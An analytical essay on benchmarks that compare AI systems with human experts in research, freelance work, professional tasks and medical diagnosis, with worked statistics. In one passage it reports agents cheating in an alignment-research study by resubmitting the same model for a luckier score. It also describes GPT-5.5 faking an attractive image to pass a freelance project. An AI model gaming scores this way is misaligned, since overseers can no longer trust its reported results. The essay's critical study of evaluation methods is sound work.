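Opus 5.5's lead over experts looks much larger when measured in compute than in final score. Both figures can be right, because progress usually slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and reaches 1 by the end. A model that is always 5% ahead will score about 1 after 20 hours, roughly half the time the expert needed, so its compute multiplier will be about 2. Saying that a model has "twice the taste" of experts may therefore suggest a much better result than a 5% higher score.

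The same effect helps explain why the two measures have grown at such different rates. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

### What "exceeds the experts" means here

The comparison favours the experts, because their baseline is the best of about three attempts per task, while the model's figure is an average. Opus 5.5 still did better, with a result equivalent to reaching the best expert's final score in about 17 of the 40 hours. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes the result.

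The statistical evidence is weaker than the interval of 1.15 to 4.37 suggests. The creators calculated it by randomly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while keeping the expert baseline fixed, so it leaves out the luck involved in which experts took part and how well they did that week. With about three experts per task, this could matter a lot, and the lower end is already close to 1. Among the other models in the table, o1 is clearly behind the experts, and the rest have intervals that include 1 even without this extra uncertainty.

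The experts also had to work in an unfamiliar way, because they could not write or see any code and an automatic monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague. It rejected between five and six proposals per expert attempt, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time and became much less common as the experts got used to the system. When Opus 4.8 was allowed to write its own code, its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84), so being unable to write code doesn't seem to hold models back. But that test involved no people, and some researchers may think better when they can work on the code themselves.

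A more serious limit is that every task comes with a clear score, whereas in real research people often have to invent their own measure of progress. The creators made versions of four tasks that hid how submissions would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, and their results would probably have suffered too. The 0.54 compares a model without the scoring function to experts who had it, so it cannot show that experts would win under equal conditions.

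Models also handled noise less carefully. Two training runs with identical settings can produce different scores because training involves random choices. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so an apparent improvement of less than about 2.8σ could easily be chance. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This probably did little harm on *TasteVal*, which uses tasks with low-noise scoring, but it could do more harm in research where results vary more.

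The creators had a model, Fable 5.0, classify 540 of the models' submissions by how much they departed from published methods. It put none in the top category, "invented", which required at least one component that did not exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions reached that category either; 20% tuned an existing method, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. The lack of invention is therefore not evidence of a gap between models and experts. Tasks with a clear score and 40 hours of computing may reward people and models for making good use of what is already known.

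"Exceeds the experts" fairly describes how efficiently Opus 5.5 improves a given score in small experiments. *TasteVal* does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and its experiments are far smaller than those leading AI companies run.

### Giving both sides the same money

An expert's attempt costs far more than a model's, even when both get the same number of GPU hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in pay at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the submission with the best visible score.

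Opus 5.0 can fall behind the experts or overtake them, depending on how much the tester spends on thinking. Its multiplier is 0.58 on the lowest effort setting, clearly behind the experts, 0.97 on medium, and 1.29 on the highest. The creators then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This cost 53% more and seemed to make it about another 1.4 times as efficient, although the difference was not statistically significant.

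Spending more does not always raise scores much. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on the 36 tasks that Xu and colleagues had collected. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task and scored 0.790 when they kept the best of three attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for about $16.50.

These scores use a cheap substitute for a human baseline. Instead of timing experts, Xu and colleagues asked the person who contributed each task for a good solution and used it to set the scale. On tasks about speed, the score is

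½ × log(model's speed-up) / log(expert's speed-up)

with a maximum of 1. If the expert made a program 10 times faster and the model makes it 32 times faster, the model scores 0.75, while matching the expert would give 0.5. On some other tasks, matching the expert gives 1, so an average over all 36 doesn't show how often a model beat the expert. There is also no record of how hard the experts tried. They had to supply a solution with a clear improvement over the starting point, which is a lower standard than the best they could do.

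Li and colleagues also checked for originality using AI judges, which rated only 3 of the 252 best solutions as novel. They conclude that current agents are closer to engineering optimisers than to fully autonomous researchers. Nobody ran the same check on the experts' solutions, so this result, like that of *TasteVal*, does not yet show a gap between models and people.

### Human working time as a yardstick

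METR's time horizon measures models without a direct contest against people. It rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, and a model's horizon is the difficulty at which it fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take people a few seconds, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The set includes the seven RE-Bench problems, and an agent passes one of these if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

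For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the typical time successful people needed for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

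The horizon for 80% success is about one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50% success, which would make it roughly 22 minutes for o3. If the ratio is exactly one-fifth, β is about 0.86, and o3 should succeed at only about 36% of tasks that take people 220 minutes.

A model with a horizon of 110 minutes may finish or fail in much less time, and it is not necessarily as good as a person who has 110 minutes. On the longer tasks, including RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The model's 50% success rate may therefore not be far below that of these people, although some of them may have stopped for reasons other than difficulty. Failed attempts do not count towards t, so the times are too low if the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

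The people were skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, but most were new to the project. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task rated at 16 hours for a contractor might take a maintainer between one and three hours. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The tasks a model can take over from a company's own senior engineers are therefore likely to be much shorter than the published horizon suggests.

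The biggest weakness is in the data for long tasks. In the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured human times, and the other ratings are estimates. The best models' time horizons now fall in this range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the estimates for long tasks are twice the true times, the measured horizon of such a model will also be about twice its true value.

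Measuring the missing times would be expensive but possible. Having three people spend eight hours on each of the other 26 tasks would take 624 hours, or about $74,000 at the rate *TasteVal* paid its experts. The real cost would be higher, because many of the tasks take longer than eight hours and some people would fail.

### One idea against 150 attempts

Two researchers at Anthropic and one at UC Berkeley compared automated researchers with people in another field where progress is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to train small models to avoid failures such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or making false statements despite having the correct information. The study assigned a team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to each of ten such failures.

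An agent proposes a training method, trains the small model for about half an hour and sees the score. It can repeat this for up to 48 hours. The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. Each failure has three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combine them with a geometric mean, so a method that brings no improvement on one test scores zero overall. They also disqualify any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

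The human experts were 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

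The terms of this comparison were far from equal. The humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. But first attempts often have a flaw that a single trial run would reveal, and under this scoring rule one flaw can be enough for a zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

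For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen, so their success was not just luck. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Another experiment in the same paper better tests the value of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with one human idea each and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could drop it if something else worked better. Both groups could test and revise their ideas, and they did about equally well. A plausible reading is that the starting idea matters little when an agent can test many others within a day. The result does not show that the human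 ideas were bad, or that starting ideas would matter as little if each test took weeks.

Being able to retry easily also encourages agents to rely on luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### When the task is a whole paper

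Opus 4.8, the model that beat the researchers' ideas and came close to the best experts on *TasteVal*, did badly when it had to write a research paper. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for spreadsheet-like data has seen before. An agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

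Both of the agent's papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agent handled all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors liked its reading of the literature, and its first ideas resembled their own. But it then tested good ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them when the results were poor, and never returned to them. In the personas project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it could not detect changes in the data from a few signals inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

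The agent could ask other AI systems to review its drafts, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It responded to the criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both attempts ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent spent its full budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

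Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and data, not their number. This seems right for these agents and is consistent with the drop in performance on *TasteVal* when models worked without a scoring function. But two papers are a small sample, and the strongest models were not tested. Anthropic limits what Fable 5 can do in advanced AI research, and tests with Opus 5 are still to come. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

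The human side of the comparison is weaker than it looks because no person tried to answer the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on them and used far more computing. With so little time, many good researchers might also have produced a paper worth rejecting. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind, which could have made them harsher. Judges who were not told who wrote the papers would not be biased by authorship, but few would know the questions as well.

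## Professional work: blind judging of finished products

Most paid work ends in a product, such as a report, a design or a spreadsheet, that can't be graded against an answer key. Researchers therefore compare AI systems with professionals by asking other people to judge the finished products. In a blind comparison, the judges don't know which product came from a person and which from an AI.

### How GDPval works

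OpenAI created *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare models with professionals across the economy. It covers 44 occupations, including film editors and compliance officers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose occupations that have a large total wage bill and involve mostly digital work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each writer based a task on their own work and supplied a request, any files needed, and a finished product. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220, five per occupation.

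A model receives the same request and files and makes its own product. People from the same occupation then rank the unlabeled products, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

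### How ties change the score

The main result is a win-or-tie rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work to be as good as or better than the human's. If graders prefer the AI's work in 40% of comparisons, prefer the human's in 30%, and call the other 30% ties, the AI's win-or-tie rate is 70%. Its score would be 40% if the tester counted only wins.

| How a tie counts | Model's score |
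|---|---|
| As a success (win-or-tie rate) | 70% |
| As half a success | 55% |
| As a failure (win rate) | 40% |

All three figures are correct. In this example, professionals also match or beat the model in 60% of comparisons.

Ties also change the score that means the two sides are level. If a share t of comparisons are ties and each side wins half of the rest, both have a win-or-tie rate of

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

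With 30% ties this is 65%. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% would be well behind, with 20% wins and 50% losses.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate of the seven models, at 47.6%, so the human experts won 52.4% of its comparisons outright. The paper says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with 47.6% unless it counts tasks differently from comparisons. In a later update, several models passed 50% and the best reached roughly 74%. That model lost about 26% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 48% or more were ties.

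*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) includes GDPval among results that developers report about their own products, and summarises the problem as "OpenAI grading OpenAI". That phrase is a little unfair, since outside professionals did the grading and a competitor's model came first. But OpenAI ran the test, chose the tasks and instructions, and recruited the graders. Margondai and colleagues trust the trend, in which scores roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models, more than the absolute scores.

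Newer models are harder to compare with professionals. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on its own adaptation of the benchmark and placed it about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol should score about 56% in direct comparisons with Astra. Astra also used far fewer turns per task (24 instead of 45), so it may have done less work on each product. An Elo gap between two models does not show whether either beats a professional.

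### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI set a different test, in which an AI agent must complete a whole freelance project to a standard a client would accept. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for samples of their past work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, games and music. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000.

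The agent receives the brief, the input files and an instruction not to ask questions. Three evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's. They give it 1 if it falls short and a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and 3 if it is also better overall. The majority decides the score, and the automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

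This is also a win-or-tie rate, but the comparison is not blind. The evaluators know which product is the freelancer's because they use it as the reference, and their training covers common failures in AI work.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

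| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |

With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points. Fable 5.2's lead is much larger than that, but Opus 5.5 and Astra appear to be only one project apart.

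Better elicitation explains part of the rise since 2025. The first agents cost an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. By July 2026, the testers allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. They also gave the agents over 30 professional programs and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Nobody has reported how the 2025 models would perform under these conditions, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better scaffolds.

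The Center says the best score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a prediction and that a percentage can't keep doubling. One more doubling from 41.3% would give about 83%, and a second would exceed 100%.

### Why the two scores differ so much

In 2025, GPT-5 had a 39.0% win rate on GDPval, according to OpenAI's cost analysis, but a 1.7% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index.

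Task length probably explains little of the gap. GDPval tasks take a professional about 7 hours on average, compared with 28.9 hours for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and models do worse on longer GDPval tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, agents succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often, so the Center does not calculate time horizons from its results. An agent may produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

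The kind of work seems to explain more. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* counts 72 file types in the freelance projects and 24 in GDPval. A client who orders a floor plan, a 3D model and a picture of the same bathroom needs all three to match, and an agent can check this only by opening each file in the right program. In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

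A project with many parts also gives an agent more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts and the agent gets each right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 92% per part, the figure is 43%. A moderate improvement on each part could therefore raise a score from near zero to above 40%, though these numbers are only illustrative.

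The choice of projects also lowers the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because models could already do many of those jobs, just as Humanity's Last Exam dropped questions that models could answer. They also left out work that requires teamwork or talking to the client, which may have raised the score. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

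The evidence from GDPval suggests that a stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index does not explain the gap, because a product can lose a GDPval comparison and still be usable. When OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5's losing products, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, and in another 23% of ratings they thought the model's work was better than the human's. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by these ratings at most about 18% of its products were unfit for use. If GDPval had only required acceptable work, GPT-5 might have scored around 80%, and the gap between the two tests would have been wider.

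*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against a list of criteria, with partial credit, but completed only 17.9% and 20.8% of the freelance projects. Both the work and the measure differ between the two tests, and a client may have no use for a design that meets two-thirds of the criteria. Mazeika and colleagues rejected detailed lists of criteria because a product can satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

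Missing context affects how well either test predicts performance in a real job. Graders considered 89% of the GDPval tasks well specified. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The freelancers also supplied everything needed to carry out their briefs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, review both benchmarks and expect progress on them to accompany gains in real usefulness, but warn that even high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions.

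### The cost of checking and of serious errors

GPT-5 completed GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the experts, counting only the time the model took. Margondai and colleagues object that such figures leave out the cost of specifying and checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues did calculate a more realistic figure, for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the product, and does the job personally if the product isn't good enough. The expected time is

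T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the professional needs for the job, and w the model's win rate. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 0.39, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The professional finishes 1.12 times faster than without the model, instead of 90 times faster. With these review times, a model must win about 28% of comparisons for trying it to save time. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so trying it made the job slower.

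Skipping the review would save more time but let serious mistakes through. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing products catastrophic, a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is at most about one in 55 of all its products. If each unreviewed product saves $361, OpenAI's estimate of the average cost of the expert's work, one catastrophic error costing about $20,000 would cancel the savings from 55 products. Neither benchmark gives such errors extra weight in its main score, so on GDPval a product that recommends fraud counts as one loss, the same as one that loses because of a badly formatted slide.

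### One professional per task

The human side of each comparison is normally one product by one person. On GDPval, that person is the task's writer (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*). A model's nine comparisons on each task all use the same human product, so one weak product can give the model nine wins. The 1,980 comparisons per model are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,980 independent comparisons would be.

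The arrangement also gives the human advantages. Task writers chose work they knew well and already had a product in mind when they wrote the request. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's product also shows the evaluators what a successful project looks like.

Beating one professional per task is much easier than beating the best in the occupation. A model whose products are as good as the professionals', with the same variation in quality, would win half of its comparisons with a single professional. Against the best of ten professionals' products for the same task, it would win one time in eleven, because each of the eleven products is equally likely to be the best.

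A model that wins 74% of comparisons with one professional would do better, but would still usually lose to the best of ten. If quality is normally distributed, with the same spread for the model and the professionals, the model's average is about 0.91 standard deviations above theirs, and it would beat the best of ten about 30% of the time. This probably overstates the best GDPval model's chances, because its 74% includes ties.

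The two benchmarks also use different groups of professionals. GDPval's task writers had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital. OpenAI valued their time at about $54 an hour using median wages, which probably understates their market rate. The average project in the Remote Labor Index paid a freelancer $633 for 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. Pay is a crude guide to skill, especially when freelancers may live in different countries, but these rates give no reason to think that models score lower on the Remote Labor Index because its professionals are more skilled. Freelancers at this rate are the right comparison for a client hiring on Upwork, but the results don't show how models compare with the world's best animators.

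Claims about a particular profession should likewise specify who the AI was compared with. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, who says that the model approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". He does not say whether any lawyers did the same tasks or how well they scored. The Remote Labor Index doesn't provide this comparison because it excluded most legal work over concerns about personal information. In finance, the human score for PRBench is only the rate at which experts agreed with one another.

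### How often graders agree

On GDPval, two experts who graded the same product agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count a loss as 0, a tie as ½ and a win as 1, and define the agreement between two grades as

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders who gave 40% wins, 30% ties and 30% losses at random would reach 55% by this measure. The experts did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

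Disagreement between graders tends to pull a model's score toward 50%. Suppose that one product is always truly better and that each grader identifies it with probability a, independently of the others. Ignoring ties, two graders agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82. A model that is truly better on 87% of tasks would then win only about 74% of comparisons, which understates its lead. But some disagreements are surely about taste, where neither grader is wrong.

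The Remote Labor Index reports a much higher agreement rate, 94.4%, but this partly reflects how bad the early agents were. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of products at random would agree with probability

0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942

At an acceptance rate of 41%, the same calculation gives only 52%. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence of the evaluators' reliability now that many more products are good enough to cause disagreement.

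In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every acceptance and found no errors in a sample of 50 rejections. With a sample that small, up to 5.8% of the rejections could still have been wrong, so the best agent's true automation rate could have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each of these judgments. That was probably enough when the flaws were as obvious as a video that was far too short or a file that would not open. Mazeika and colleagues expect that as AI work improves, it will take longer to assess and evaluators will agree less often.

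Specialists disagree in medicine as well. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors blindly compare answers from four AI systems. None of the answers came from doctors. Two doctors who judged the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Corrected for chance, agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 for most qualities and only 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

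### Models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers would like a model to do it. OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's own strong models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

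A small gap in agreement can cause a large error in the final score. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its results for four older agents matched the human evaluators' combined acceptance rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
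| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models almost correctly but gave the two newest ones more than twice their true scores. It had been tuned on weak work, so it had not learned to recognize the more convincing mistakes of stronger models. For the bathroom project, for example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A person who opens the 3D file can see this immediately, but the judge has trouble operating the software, as do the agents it is judging.

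AI judges can even get the ranking wrong when systems are close in quality. Feng and colleagues gave three models the same comparisons as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors that the best system was OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially highly, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the doctors' (−0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). The three models' combined judgments did little better, with a correlation of −0.07.

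The doctors' preference for OpenEvidence may also be biased, because the company sent out the surveys, the main set of questions came from its users, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. Doctors without accounts also preferred it, but by a smaller margin. This possible bias matters less for the comparison of human and model judges, since both saw the same questions and answers.

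## Medical diagnosis: which doctors, and with what help

In other medical studies, doctors compete with the AI systems instead of grading them. The most prominent recent one, a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, tested MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), software that guides a language model through a medical case. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". The doctors in the study were generalists, although the company uses this term for a system that outperforms the best human experts and health systems, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Microsoft*.

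### How sequential diagnosis works

Many earlier tests gave the model all the facts of a case at once. In sequential diagnosis, the participant has to find them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Microsoft study, describes such a test, built from 304 consecutive teaching cases in the New England Journal of Medicine.

1. The participant, who is either a doctor or an AI system, reads a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, breathing failure, cloudy patches on his lung images and a high share of red cells in his blood.
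2. The participant asks questions or orders tests by name. A request for "blood work" is too vague.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper answers from the full case file. If the original doctors never ran a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end.
4. The cost builds up, at $300 per visit plus a price for each test from an American health system's list.
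5. The participant commits to one diagnosis. A second language model compares it with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more, which means that the patient's treatment would hardly change, counts as correct.

Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possibly problematic but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. Microsoft's doctors graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automated grader on five. They thought the grader was too strict in four of those cases, so the grading is probably not a major source of error.

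### The result and the doctors' score

The published study added 325 emergency cases from records at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
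| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

On the journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 2.3 times as often as the doctors. The preprint reported four times as often, and the difference comes almost entirely from the doctors' scores. The doctors in the preprint averaged 19.9% and could not look anything up, since a web search might have led them to the published case. Access to reference materials may explain much of the rise to 36.1%, although the two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways.

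The preprint's human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which encourages speed over care.

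The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right. Each doctor saw about 36 cases, so if all of them had been equally skilled, the top score would have been about 33% by luck. The top scorer was probably better than the others, but luck may explain part of the lead. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 49.3% with only a basic prompt.

Microsoft also says that the tests MAI-DxO chose cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint, in which the doctors' tests cost $2,963 per case and those chosen by the standard version of MAI-DxO cost $4,735. Doctors with reference materials may have ordered many more tests, or Microsoft may have used a cheaper setting or different prices. The costs in both versions are estimates, not hospital bills.

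### How much the software adds

MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

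Across all the journal cases, though, most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports the GPT-5 results below, and Inc. Russia, a business site, reports the other two.

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | about 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |

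GPT-5 alone beat the doctors by about 43 points, and MAI-DxO added only four more, but it cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. MAI-DxO made almost no difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and that the software is meant to balance accuracy against cost. That may explain the emergency results, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.5 on the journal cases. Working alone, GPT-5.5 scored seven points lower than GPT-5, and it then gained about 15 points from MAI-DxO. Prompting is a likelier explanation, since GPT-5's 78.9% came from a short, basic prompt. Better instructions might have achieved some of the same gains without the extra software.

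### The missing specialists

Specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this difficult, and Microsoft tested neither. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* and other news reports raised this objection. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist for advanced tests, but Microsoft's rules required family doctors to finish each case alone.

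Pooling shows how much a team could change the result. If four doctors each solved 36.1% of the cases, independently of one another, at least one of them would be right in

1 − 0.639⁴ = 0.833

or about 83% of cases, the same as MAI-DxO. Four real generalists would do worse than this, because a case that baffles one tends to baffle the others, and somebody would still have to recognise the right answer. Specialists might do better, since they would know things that none of the generalists knew. The score of a hospital team could therefore be almost anywhere between 36% and well above 83%.

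Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether an AI system should be compared with individual doctors or with hospital-like teams. They also suggest that such systems could be most useful in remote places with few doctors. The 36.1% is the right baseline for a clinic with one generalist and no one to refer patients to, but it cannot support a claim about the best human experts.

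Specialists are hard to test fairly because sending each case to the right kind of specialist gives away part of the answer. Working out whether a fever comes from an infection, a cancer or an immune disease is often half of the diagnosis. A better test would give each case to a generalist who could refer it to any specialist, and would measure both the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the cost of the extra consultations.

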